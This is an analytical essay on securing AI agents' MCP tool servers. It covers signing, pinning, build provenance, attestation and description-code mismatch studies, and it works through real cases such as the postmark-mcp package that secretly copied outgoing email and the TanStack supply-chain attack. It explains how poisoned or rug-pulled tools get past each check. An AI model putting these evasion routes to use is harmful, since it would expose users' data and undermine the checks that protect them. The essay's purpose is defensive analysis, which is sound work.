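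### Does signing filter out bad publishers?

One objection is that the example assumed its own conclusion by having honest and dishonest publishers sign equally often. Signing takes effort, and a certificate costs money and usually requires a name, so careless and anonymous publishers might not sign. If 40% of honest publishers signed and only 10% of dishonest ones did, the likelihood ratio would be 4. A signature would then raise the odds that a publisher is honest from 19:1 to 76:1, a substantial gain.

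Hardly any signed MCP tools exist, so nobody can yet measure whether the rates differ like this for them. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software. Trend Micro's *Understanding Code Signing Abuse in Malware Campaigns* examined 3 million software downloads and found that malicious files were signed about twice as often as benign ones. The last column below divides the benign signing rate by the rate for each type of malicious file. A number above 1 means that a signature made a file less likely to be of that type.

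| Type of file | Share signed | Likelihood ratio in favor of benign |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 30.7% | – |
| Bankers, which steal banking details | 1.2% | 26 |
| Bots, which let an attacker control the machine | 1.5% | 20 |
| Ransomware | 44.4% | 0.7 |
| Droppers, which install other malware | 85.6% | 0.4 |
| All malicious files | 66% | 0.5 |

Signing filtered out some kinds of malware very well, but overall a signature was a mild warning sign. At a ratio of 0.5, it would lower odds of 19 to 1 to about 9 to 1. According to Trend Micro, signing is expensive, so criminals pay to sign the files that run first on a victim's machine, such as droppers, and leave the later ones unsigned. A malicious tool resembles a dropper in this respect, because its definition is the first thing a client checks.

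These figures date from around 2018, and the malicious total includes adware and other merely unwanted programs. More recent data show that bad publishers still obtain valid signatures. Zhao and colleagues collected 3.2 million signed malicious files, of which about 1.9 million had certificates from publicly trusted authorities. Most of those were also unwanted programs, but about 228,000 were outright malware. Because the study collected only malicious files, it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

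Web certification has produced the same perverse result. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School studied TRUSTe, a company whose seal websites displayed to reassure visitors. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that in a sample of more than 500,000 leading sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. Edelman discloses there that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the service that supplied the ratings. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* reports that the gap remained among complex commercial sites. Edelman attributes the gap to adverse selection, because sites could get the seal without much checking and those that visitors had reason to distrust had the most to gain from it.

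The filter may catch carelessness better than dishonesty, because a publisher has to set up keys and remember to sign each release, but software can do both automatically, as AG2's server does. A publisher who handles keys perfectly may also never have looked at what a database library does to old notes. The MCPS levels that require tool signatures also require the authority to confirm that the publisher controls its web address, but a person can control a web address without telling users who they are.

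Any filtering effect is also likely to weaken as signing spreads. While signatures are optional, dishonest publishers can reach users without them. If the main clients began to refuse unsigned tools, anyone who wanted users would have to sign, and signing rates might become 95% for honest publishers and 90% for dishonest ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.06, so a signature would raise the odds that a publisher is honest only from 19 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The ratio would stay high only if signatures were harder for dishonest publishers to get or easier for them to lose.

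## Whether the code that runs is the code described

A rug pull can change an approved tool's definition, or change its code and leave the definition alone. A client can detect a changed definition by comparing it with the old one, but this comparison can't detect a change to the code alone. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, lists both kinds of rug pull, along with servers that redirect traffic to an attacker's machine, libraries that become malicious in an update, and small changes that gradually add up to a different tool.

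### Pinning a definition

With pinning, the client blocks `search_notes` or asks for approval again if a newly fetched definition of the tool doesn't match the stored hash. According to *MCP-38*, MCP clients in March 2026 didn't alert users when a definition changed.

Users can add pinning from outside the client. PyPI's *mcpseal* page describes a free program that starts each server the client uses, hashes its tools and saves the hashes in a lock file, which a team can store with its code. The program then routes the client's calls through a proxy that blocks any tool whose hash has changed. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification includes a similar hash, called a tool fingerprint.

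A pin covers only the fields that go into the hash, just as a signature covers only the signed fields. The mcpseal hash covers the name, description and input schema, and Microsoft defines its fingerprint as a hash of the description and schema. Neither definition lists annotations, so a changed `readOnlyHint` would go undetected, as it does under MCPS. In *hardened-mcp-server*, the developer jkelly-dev1 tested the choice of fields with real servers on the July 2026 protocol. A pin on what the approval dialog had displayed caught only one of eight changes. This was a personal learning project, so the ratio is weak evidence about commercial clients, but any client that hashes only the visible text will miss changes to everything else. Hashing the whole definition avoids this problem but triggers an alarm whenever a publisher corrects a typo.

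Because a hash alone doesn't show who made a change, Bhatt and colleagues combine pinning with signatures and version numbers in ETDI, and the user has to approve each new version. When a definition arrives, an ETDI client does the following:

1. It verifies the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if verification fails.
2. It looks for an earlier approval of the same tool. If it finds none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
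3. If the version number matches the approved one, it compares the hashes. If they differ, it records possible tampering and asks the user again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve the update.
5. If the version is older, it logs a warning and leaves the response to the client's policy.
6. It stores the version, hash and permissions for next time.

The tampering warning in step 3 is slightly misleading. The signature check has already passed by then, so the new text must come from someone who holds the publisher's key. The publisher probably edited the definition without changing its version number.

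Step 5 helps with the replay problem that the Assay and MCPS drafts leave unsolved. Because ETDI signs the version number, a client that has approved version 2 of `search_notes` can recognize version 1 as out of date, but a client that has never seen version 2 can't. The paper's sample code logs the warning, then stores the older definition as the approved one and accepts the tool. A developer who copied the code without adding a policy would therefore accept the replayed definition.

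### Trusting the first version seen

A pin preserves whatever definition the client saw first, an approach security engineers call trust on first use. If `search_notes` contained a hidden instruction at installation, the client would protect the poisoned definition from any change, including a later correction. Pinning works well against an intruder who breaks into an honest publisher's server after installation, but not at all against a publisher who is malicious from the start.

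MCP Hangar is a program that supervises MCP traffic. Its design decision record *ADR-004* (2026) rejects automatic pinning of the first version as a security risk and has an administrator approve each new hash instead. The administrator can refuse a suspicious definition, but may miss instructions written in the invisible characters that Rashidi tested. A signature helps at first contact by showing that the first copy was signed with a key the client already trusts.

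MCP Hangar's design follows SEP-1766, a proposal to build digest pinning into MCP. The proposal would require every server to publish a SHA-256 digest, or hash, for each of its tools, so that clients could pin a version and detect changes. Clients would still have to compute the digest themselves, because a malicious server could send the approved digest with an altered definition.

SEP-1766 was open and unmerged on May 1, 2026, according to MCP Hangar. It isn't in the Model Context Protocol project's index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October 5, but that doesn't mean the project rejected it. Under the project's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a sponsor, usually a working group, before formal review. A proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant, but its supporters can revive it by finding one. MCP Hangar's developers decided not to wait.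 They thought outright rejection was unlikely and expected to need only small adjustments if the final format differed from theirs.

### Changed code behind the same definition

Suppose an intruder at the note company rewrites the search function so that it deletes each note after returning it. The server still sends the same 379 bytes. The hash matches the pin, the version number is unchanged, and the signature still verifies because it covers only the definition's text.

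Bhatt and colleagues give a similar example. A user approves version 1.0 of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper", which asks for permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later the provider alters the code so that the tool also searches the user's Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The provider keeps the label "v1.0" so that the user isn't asked to approve the tool again.

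ETDI partly addresses this by including a hash of the backend's interface contract in the signed definition. The backend is the service that does the tool's work, and the contract is a document listing the requests the backend accepts and the format of its replies. For `search_notes`, the contract might specify that the backend accepts a phrase and returns a list of matching notes. If the company added an optional setting that archived the matches, the contract would change, and so would its hash. The company would have to sign a new version of the definition, and the user would see a new request for approval.

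The intruder's version of `search_notes` also accepts a phrase and returns a list of matches, so its contract and hash stay the same even though the notes disappear. The wallpaper tool can likewise start uploading files without changing its interface. The paper argues that the contract hash makes "such backend changes transparent", which is true of changes to the contract but not to the logic behind it. Even a changed contract is detected only if the publisher updates the hash, and a provider willing to reuse an old version number could as easily reuse an old hash. The contract hash is more useful against honest mistakes, such as one team changing a backend without telling the team that maintains the tool definition.

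ETDI's signed permissions don't guarantee that the running code matches its description either. Many are OAuth scopes, which are limits written into the access token that a program presents to an online service. The service can refuse requests that exceed those limits. But a program on the user's own computer doesn't need a token to open the Documents folder, so something else, such as the operating system, would have to stop it.

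### The postmark-mcp package

A real MCP server changed in this way in September 2025. Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses' software, kept the code for an official MCP server on GitHub. Someone else copied that code and published it under the same name, `postmark-mcp`, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The package let developers' AI assistants send email through Postmark.

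ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to September 15. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to September 17, added a line of code that sent the publisher a blind copy of every outgoing email, including any passwords or invoices in it. Koi, the security company that reported the package, found no other change in that version.

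Koi warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but going by these dates, `postmark-mcp` took two days. Many harmless versions therefore aren't evidence that a tool has been harmless for a long time.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* describes the publisher, "phanpak", as an independent software engineer in Paris. Koi says the developer had a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Postmark denied involvement and said it had never published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. The package therefore impersonated Postmark from the beginning and became a rug pull in version 1.0.16.

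Koi found the malicious code after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behavior and its researchers read the code. No signature or definition check exposed it. Koi published its findings on September 25, eight days after the malicious release. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious and vulnerable packages, confirms that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* report on a later version, 1.0.18, flags it as malware but lists no known vulnerabilities, so a scanner that looked only for those would have passed it.

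The package wasn't signed, but it's possible to work out how each check would have treated the update from 1.0.15 to 1.0.16:

| Check | What the client compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned definition | Hash of each tool's definition | No change |
| Signed definition | Signature from phanpak's key | Still valid |
| ETDI contract hash | Interface of Postmark's email service | No change |
| Pinned package | Version number or hash of the program | Changed |

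Only the last check looks at the program itself. A developer who had pinned the version at 1.0.15 would have kept the clean copy. Chi, in *Pin your MCP server versions*, reports that most beginners' guides to MCP servers leave the version number out of the installation command, so the server can change from one session to the next. But pinning a package has the same weakness as pinning a definition. Someone who first installed `postmark-mcp` on September 18 and pinned it would have pinned the malicious version. The package's developer deleted it from npm when Koi got in touch, but the copies already on users' machines went on forwarding email.

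Koi estimates the damage at 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, which the company calls a guess. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week, assumes a fifth of them represent active organizations, and counts 10 to 50 emails a day for each organization.

### Package digests and build provenance

A local server runs on the user's computer, so the client or the installer has the program file and can hash it. If the publisher included that hash in the signed definition, the signature would cover the code indirectly. Adding a single line to the program would change its hash, and the client would detect the mismatch with the signed one. Lampson and colleagues proposed much the same check for a machine loading a program. None of the three MCP signing designs lists a field for a package hash, although Assay's signature would cover one if a publisher added it.

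A matching digest shows that a file is identical to the one someone hashed earlier. It doesn't show who wrote the program or what is in it. It may also leave out much of the code that runs, because many packages download other libraries during installation. A container image bundles a program with its libraries, so one digest covers both. Neither digest covers code the program fetches while running or the online services it calls.

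A reviewer judging what a program does would rather read its source code than the finished package, and so needs evidence that the package was built from that source. Docker, which runs a catalog of MCP servers packaged as container images, ties each image to a commit, a snapshot of the source code with its own identifier. Build provenance records this link in a signed statement that lists the package's hash, the source repository, the build service and the instructions the service followed.

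Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets publishers sign provenance without keeping a long-lived private key. When an automated build starts, the build service gives it a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the workflow, which is the set of instructions the build follows. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate for that identity, which the build uses to sign its provenance. Anyone can later hash the package, compare the hash with the one in the signed provenance, and check which repository and workflow the provenance names.

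SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading such evidence. The levels below come from its *Build* track, which covers turning source code into a package.

| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| L2 | A hosted build service signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
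| L3 | The build service is hardened | Tampering during the build |

L2 would have been enough to expose `postmark-mcp` as an impersonation if the client had known which repository to expect. The publisher, phanpak, didn't control Postmark's repository and couldn't have obtained provenance that named it. But a client that required only some valid provenance could still have accepted the package. If phanpak had built version 1.0.16 from a personal repository, the provenance would have been valid and accurate, and the extra recipient would have been visible in the source code. Even L3 would have certified only that the build service had faithfully packaged the malicious line.

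### Valid provenance on malicious packages: TanStack

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, one of which has more than 12 million downloads a week. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm within six minutes. The packages stole passwords, keys and other credentials from the machines that installed them. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) calls the attack the first documented case of a malicious npm package with valid SLSA provenance.

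A configuration mistake let code from an outside contributor influence the automated system that builds TanStack's releases, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarizes the project's postmortem. When the next genuine release began, the attackers' code was running inside it and could publish under the project's identity, even though the attackers had never stolen TanStack's npm credentials.

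The SLSA project's analysis found that the build was compromised even though its signed provenance was accurate. The provenance correctly named the builder, the repository and the release workflow, and it was indistinguishable from the provenance on legitimate TanStack packages. But it didn't certify that the code running in the build was the code TanStack's developers meant to run.

Several reports, including Snyk's, described the provenance as Build Level 3 (L3). SLSA disputes this, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated from one another. At L3, one build must not be able to plant files in another's cache, affect the environment of a later build or reach the platform's signing secrets. The attack did all three, and SLSA concludes that an L3 platform would have prevented it. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its conclusion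 follows from the requirements, since the attack depended on one build contaminating another. L3 still requires trust in whoever controls the build workflow, because developers on GitHub currently reach that level by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own.

Stricter provenance checks would have made little difference against the malicious TanStack packages. SLSA acknowledges that a client that required the expected builder would have accepted them. Snyk advises projects to configure npm to accept releases only from a named workflow and branch. That is sensible against other attacks, but these releases came from the real release workflow on the main branch, so they would have satisfied the rule.

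The build logs showed that both runs that published malicious packages had failed because the attackers' code broke the project's tests, but ordinary provenance checkers don't look at whether a run succeeded. Outside researchers noticed the packages within about 20 minutes, and TanStack learned of the attack from them. According to InfoQ, TanStack thinks the compromise could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the tests hadn't failed. As with `postmark-mcp`, examining the packages' contents revealed the problem when checking signatures did not. Snyk says automated analysis flagged all 84 packages within six minutes of publication.

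The malware also spread by itself to more than 170 packages from other publishers, including two that appear from their names to be MCP servers, `cmux-agent-mcp` and `nextmove-mcp`. The monitoring company Grafana Labs was among the organizations affected downstream. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attackers had reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

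If an attacker hijacked the note company's build in the same way, a client could still find that the definition of `search_notes` had a valid signature, the package matched its published hash, and the provenance named the right repository. Another party could reveal the problem by rebuilding the same source on separate machines and comparing the result with the published package. If builds are reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same file, a package from the hijacked build would differ from the clean copy. Rebuilding wouldn't have helped with `postmark-mcp` if the malicious line was in the source, since every rebuild would have included it.

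SLSA's newer Source Track covers an earlier stage. It records how each change entered the source code and whether the change met the project's review rules. For a one-person project such as phanpak's, an accurate record would have shown that nobody else had reviewed the added line. A client could treat that as a reason for caution, but most small projects would also lack a second reviewer.

### Remote servers and hardware attestation

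With a remote server, the client has no package to hash. The note company could publish its source code with L3 provenance and still run a different program on its own machines.

Remote attestation lets a machine give evidence of what it is running. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, which the rest of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with the chip's key. The client checks the signature using the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects. The client can also send a random number for the processor to include in the signed report, so the server can't reuse an old report.

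Build provenance could supply the hash the client needs to check against. It would link a commit in the note company's repository to a package hash, and attestation would link that hash to the program answering the client's calls. If both links held, they would establish which source code the program was built from. They wouldn't establish whether that code deletes notes, and the attestation wouldn't cover a database outside the sealed area.

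cMCP, an open-source MCP project described by the Agentic AI Foundation, uses attestation for a narrower purpose. The software sits between an agent and its tools. Inside the sealed area, it checks each call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The hardware report includes a hash of the policy, so an outsider can confirm that the approved rules were in force.

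That certifies the checkpoint but not the tools behind it. If an agent had used `postmark-mcp` through cMCP, the call would have passed the policy check as an ordinary request to send an email, because the server would have added the hidden recipient only afterward.

Attestation also depends on the hardware. The Agentic AI Foundation mentions an attack in which someone with physical access inserts a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. If the note company runs its own machines, its staff have that access, and they work for the publisher whose word the client was trying not to rely on. Renting machines from a cloud provider would make the attack harder for the company, but the client would then have to trust the provider's staff as well as the chip maker.

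## Checking a declaration against behavior

Even when a client has identified exactly which program will run, the tool's definition may describe it incorrectly. MCP doesn't require anyone to check. Several research teams have compared descriptions with code in published servers and found many mismatches.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

The most detailed comparison comes from Fudan University in June 2026. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call a tool inconsistent if either of these conditions holds:

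claimed function ≠ actual function

actual effects ⊄ disclosed effects

The symbol ⊄ means "are not all among". The function has to match exactly, so a tool that does less or more than its description says is inconsistent. An undisclosed effect also counts as an inconsistency, but a warning about an effect that never happens does not. "Description" here means the tool's name, input schema and text, not its annotations.

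They divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate each with a file-search tool. The last column of the table below applies each example to a tool whose `readOnlyHint` is true.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does | Is the hint correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage | Yes |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files | Yes |
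| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file | No |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches by name | Yes |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | First indexes the whole disk | Not if it saves the index |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | First opens the folder to every user of the machine | No |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search phrase | Arguably |

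To find such cases, the team built a program called DCIChecker. It works on source code and never runs the tools:

1. It finds each tool by looking for four common ways of registering one in Python, and extracts the description.
2. It collects the function that handles the call and the project's own functions that this one calls, down to three levels. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and file deletions.
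3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description is consistent with the code.
4. It separately asks the model whether the two are inconsistent.
5. If the answers agree, including on the subtype, it accepts them. If not, it gives the model both lines of reasoning and asks for a final decision.

The program asks twice because the wording of the question affects the model's answer. On 400 tools that the researchers had checked by hand, the program found only 47% of the inconsistencies with the first question alone. With the second alone, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. With both questions and the final decision, it found 97.46% of the inconsistencies (recall), and 96.00% of its alarms were correct (precision).

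That recall is too high for the collection as a whole. Half of the 400 tools were ones the program had flagged and half were ones it had passed, but in the full collection it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. The researchers found inconsistencies in five of the 200 passed tools, or 2.5%. At that rate, the program would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools among the 15,123 it passed in the full collection. It correctly flagged about 1,830, so its recall would be about 83%. Because this estimate rests on only five cases, anything from the high 60s to the low 90s is plausible.

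DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) and at least one tool on 775 of 2,214 servers (35%). Excluding the 2,170 tools with no description to check, it flagged 11.2%. Of the flagged tools, 60% were on just 183 servers.

Some of the cases would matter a lot to users. One trading tool was described as requiring the user's explicit approval before placing an order, but its code placed orders without asking for approval. A PDF converter described as local uploaded the file to an outside service. A tool meant to repeat a message also returned a secret key. Any of these could be an honest mistake, such as a description that nobody updated when the code changed.

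Most of the flagged tools were less dangerous. The most common problem, at 35.4%, was overclaiming, which can waste an agent's time but doesn't make a read-only tool write anything. Undisclosed side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of flagged tools, or about 2.5% of all tools. The 9.93% flag rate therefore doesn't estimate how often a read-only hint would be false.

Two studies from February 2026 covered more servers in less depth. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for 18 kinds of defect across 10,831 servers. They counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 931 of undeclared behavior, 773 of side effects missing from the description and 572 of described behavior that didn't exist. The paper treats some of its counts as servers and others as tools, so they are hard to convert into rates. A small model, gpt-4o-mini,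 identified and categorized the defects.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much a description's wording affects which tool the model picks. When servers offered equivalent functions, the model chose the one whose description met the study's quality standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. An appealing but false description could presumably get a tool chosen in the same way.

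The other study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found substantial mismatches between code and documentation in about 13% of 10,240 servers. The documentation included files such as the README, the introductory file in a code repository, so a function missing from the README could count against a server even if its tool definition was accurate. The documentation for one server, `zerops-mcp`, described read-only access to GitHub, but the code contained an undocumented function that changed user information.

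### How often the hints themselves are wrong

There is less evidence on annotations. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues examined tools from 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry. They counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. About 5.4% of the destructive tools their software detected were annotated as read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. Including destructive tools that the software missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

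Some of these hints may be defensible. MCP defines a tool that only adds things as non-destructive, and a publisher could argue that sending an email only adds a message. Language models also did most of the labeling. Two people checked a sample, and whenever they disagreed with the models about destructiveness, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless.

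The 5.4% is the share of destructive tools that carry a reassuring hint, but a client also needs the share of reassuring hints that are false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tools are destructive and 5 of those carry a reassuring hint, as do 450 of the 900 harmless tools. Then 5 of the 455 reassuring hints, or 1.1%, are false. If only 45 harmless tools carried such a hint, the share would be 10%.

Many hints may not reflect a decision about the individual tool. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers. A single publisher supplied 45% of them and had filled in all four hints on every one. The most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covered 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% of tools from other publishers. The researchers didn't call any tools, so the census can't show whether that publisher's hints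 were accurate. It does show that a filled-in hint is weak evidence that somebody considered whether it fit the tool.

Signing every definition in these samples would not have corrected any of the mismatches. In one that Shi and colleagues found, the tool was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

### Proof-carrying code

There is a way to support a claim about behavior without trusting the person who makes it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) starts from the objection that signatures on programs depend on "personal authority", since even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. In Necula's scheme, the program comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof:

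1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do and under what conditions.
2. The producer writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy and sends both the program and the proof.
3. The recipient works out from the program it received exactly what needs proving, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the proof is valid, the recipient can run the program as often as it likes without further safety checks.

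Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give a small example. The kernel, the core of an operating system, keeps a table in which each entry has two parts, a tag and a data value. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. In outline, this program adds 1 to the data when it is allowed to:

```
1  read the data
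2  read the tag
3  add 1 to the data
4  if the tag is 0, go to line 6
5  write the data back
6  stop
```

The kernel works backward through the program. Line 5 needs permission to write the data, but because of line 4 it needs that permission only when the tag isn't zero. Lines 1 and 2 need permission to read. The program is therefore safe if this statement is true:

may read data ∧ may read tag ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → may write data)

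The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The statement follows from the policy, and the proof spells out the steps. If an attacker removed line 4, the kernel would derive a different statement, ending in an unconditional "may write data". That statement doesn't follow from the policy, because the tag could be zero, so it has no valid proof. If an attacker changed the program but the proof remained valid, the new program would also be safe, so the scheme needs no signature.

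Checking the proof for this example took 1.4 milliseconds on a 1990s workstation, and the checker was about five pages of code. Necula and Lee also produced proofs for four packet filters, small programs of 8 to 47 instructions that decide which network traffic an application receives. Their software took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it could do so unaided, and 1 to 3 milliseconds to check one.

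For `search_notes`, the client's policy might be that the program never changes the notes file. The note company would supply a proof of this along with the program, and the client would check the proof against the package it was about to run. The client would no longer need to assume that the company was honest or understood its own code, but it would still have to trust its proof checker, the policy and the underlying machine. A policy that covered only the notes file also wouldn't prevent the program from sending data elsewhere.

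Whoever writes the client's policy must also decide what "read-only" means. Li and colleagues give the example of a tool that looks up a user's profile and also records the time of the lookup in the database without disclosing it. MCP defines a read-only tool as one that does not modify its environment, and adding the timestamp is arguably a modification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a read-only tool more strictly as one with "no side effects". A formal policy would have to specify whether a read-only tool may record access times.

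### Why no checker works for every program

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Necula and Lee warn that finding proofs can't be fully automated in general, and Necula doubted that proving programs correct after writing them would work for programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that could produce a proof while translating source code into machine code. Those doubts concern the tools of the 1990s. Better methods of finding proofs would extend the scheme to more programs, and recipients could keep the same checker.

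No checker, however well built, can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever delete a note. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the checker on its own code. If the answer was "never deletes", the program would delete a note, and if the answer was "deletes", it would stop without deleting anything. The checker would be wrong in both cases. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

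The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that sometimes gives no answer. A cautious checker could reject any version of `search_notes` containing an operation that might write to a file, even if the program would never run that operation. It would reject some harmless tools, such as one that saved temporary results, but no tool it accepted would write to a file. It would also have to reject programs that build new code while running, because it couldn't inspect that code in advance.

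Another way around the theorem is to restrict the programs. The packet filters could jump forward but never back, so they had no loops, and a filter with 47 instructions always finished within 47 steps. A program this limited can't contain the checker, so it can't be used to build the contradiction. A publisher could write `search_notes` in a query language that has no command for changing data. The client would then only need to confirm that the tool used that language and that the software running the queries was sound.

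### Static analysis and testing

Most tools are written in general-purpose languages and come without a proof, so reviewers use weaker methods. Static analysis examines code without running it. In principle it can cover every path through a program, including one that runs only on a particular date, but the analyzer first has to find the code. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that standard analyzers often miss MCP tools because they look for the fixed patterns of web frameworks, while developers register tools in many ways. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), static analysis detected the risky capabilities in both Python test servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones.

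An analyzer also has to look for mismatches between a tool's description and its code. Shi and colleagues ran two general security scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on 197 tools with confirmed inconsistencies. Semgrep flagged 5 and Bandit 34, compared with 192 for DCIChecker. The comparison favors DCIChecker because the researchers had used its verdicts to pick the sample. Still, a scanner that looks for insecure code has no basis for flagging a well-written function that does something other than what its description says.

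DCIChecker can also miss some behavior. At its three-level limit, 43% of the remaining calls went to outside libraries, whose code it doesn't follow. If a database library deleted old notes during every search, DCIChecker would probably not detect the deletions.

Testing means running the tool and observing what happens. To test `search_notes`, a reviewer could copy the notes, run a search and check whether the notes still match the copy. The reviewer doesn't need to understand the code. In the *Auditing MCP Servers* comparison, running the servers in an isolated environment revealed risky behavior in all nine. Anyone who tested `postmark-mcp` version 1.0.16 and watched the outgoing mail would have seen the hidden recipient.

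Ordinary tests can't prove that a read-only hint is true, though a single failure proves it false. If a tool deletes a note in one call out of 1,000, a reviewer who makes 100 calls will see no deletions about 90% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. Detecting a deletion with 95% probability takes about 3,000 calls. These figures assume that the deletions are random. A dishonest publisher could make the tool delete notes only after a certain date, or only from accounts with at least 50 notes, and the reviewer might never trigger a deletion.

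Many servers also can't be tested without extra work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally run servers at random and tried to start each one once, without credentials. Only 195 completed the opening exchange of messages, while 53 needed credentials and 150 failed for other reasons.

### Signed reports from an analyst

A client can't repeat all this work for every tool, so it might rely on an analyst who publishes a signed report that `search_notes` is read-only. The signature proves only who made the report, so the client still needs grounds for trusting the analyst. Trusting an independent analyst can be better than trusting the publisher, because the analyst has less reason to lie and may have looked more carefully. A useful report would include the package's hash, the method and the date, so the client could tell which version it covered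 and how much the analyst had examined.

Chen and colleagues, whose work Afsar cites, manually checked a sample of alerts from MCP security scanners and confirmed fewer than half.

By the estimates above from the Fudan data, about 13% of tools with descriptions are inconsistent with them, compared with only 2.5% of those that DCIChecker passes. A clean result would therefore raise the odds that a description is accurate from about 7 to 1 to about 39 to 1. These odds apply to ordinary tools, since the test sets contained real and synthetic mismatches but no code written to mislead the model judging it. A dishonest publisher could run the same kind of check in private and adjust the code until it passed.

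### Which hints can be checked

For each of the four hints, only the value that lets a client be less careful needs evidence. That value is a claim about every possible call, so a single counterexample refutes it.

| Hint | A test refutes it if | A proof has to show that |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Something has changed after a call | The program can't reach any operation that changes its environment |
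| `destructiveHint: false` | A call deletes or overwrites something | Every change only adds something new |
| `idempotentHint: true` | A second identical call has a further effect | One call and two calls always leave the same result |
| `openWorldHint: false` | The tool contacts an outside party | The program can reach only a fixed, known set of systems |

`readOnlyHint` is the declaration best suited to proof when a tool is small and local. If `search_notes` opened one file on the user's computer, looked for a phrase and returned the matches, a checker could follow every operation. It would only need to confirm that nothing in the program could write, whether or not the search gave good results. Checking that a small program has no network access is similarly easy. The operating system could also enforce either limit while the tool ran, which would make a proof less necessary.

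`destructiveHint: false` is harder to establish because the same operation can be harmless or destructive depending on what data already exists. A tool that saves a note under a title adds a note if the title is new, but may overwrite one if it isn't. A proof would have to show that the program always checks for an existing note before saving and that no other program can create one with the same title between the check and the save.

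Whether `idempotentHint` is accurate also depends on what happens between calls. Repeating a `purge_notes` call that deletes every note containing "boiler" should have no further effect if no such notes have been added since the first call. But if the user writes a new note containing "boiler" after the first call, and the client repeats the call because the reply got lost, the tool will delete the new note. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* points out that the hint doesn't provide an idempotency key, an identifier that would let the server recognize the second request as a repeat of the first.

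Checking a declaration is much harder when a local tool calls an outside service. A proof about the program on the user's computer could show that it sends only search requests to the note company, but not that the company's machines leave the notes unchanged when they receive one. Many tools call outside services. Shi and colleagues found 7,562 sensitive operations in their collection, and nearly half were network requests.

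A client can't see any of a remote tool's code. Afsar found that 49.7% of the 24,135 servers in the official registry in August 2026 were available only remotely. Even a valid proof from the note company would need remote attestation to tie it to the running program, and the proof would also have to cover the company's database.

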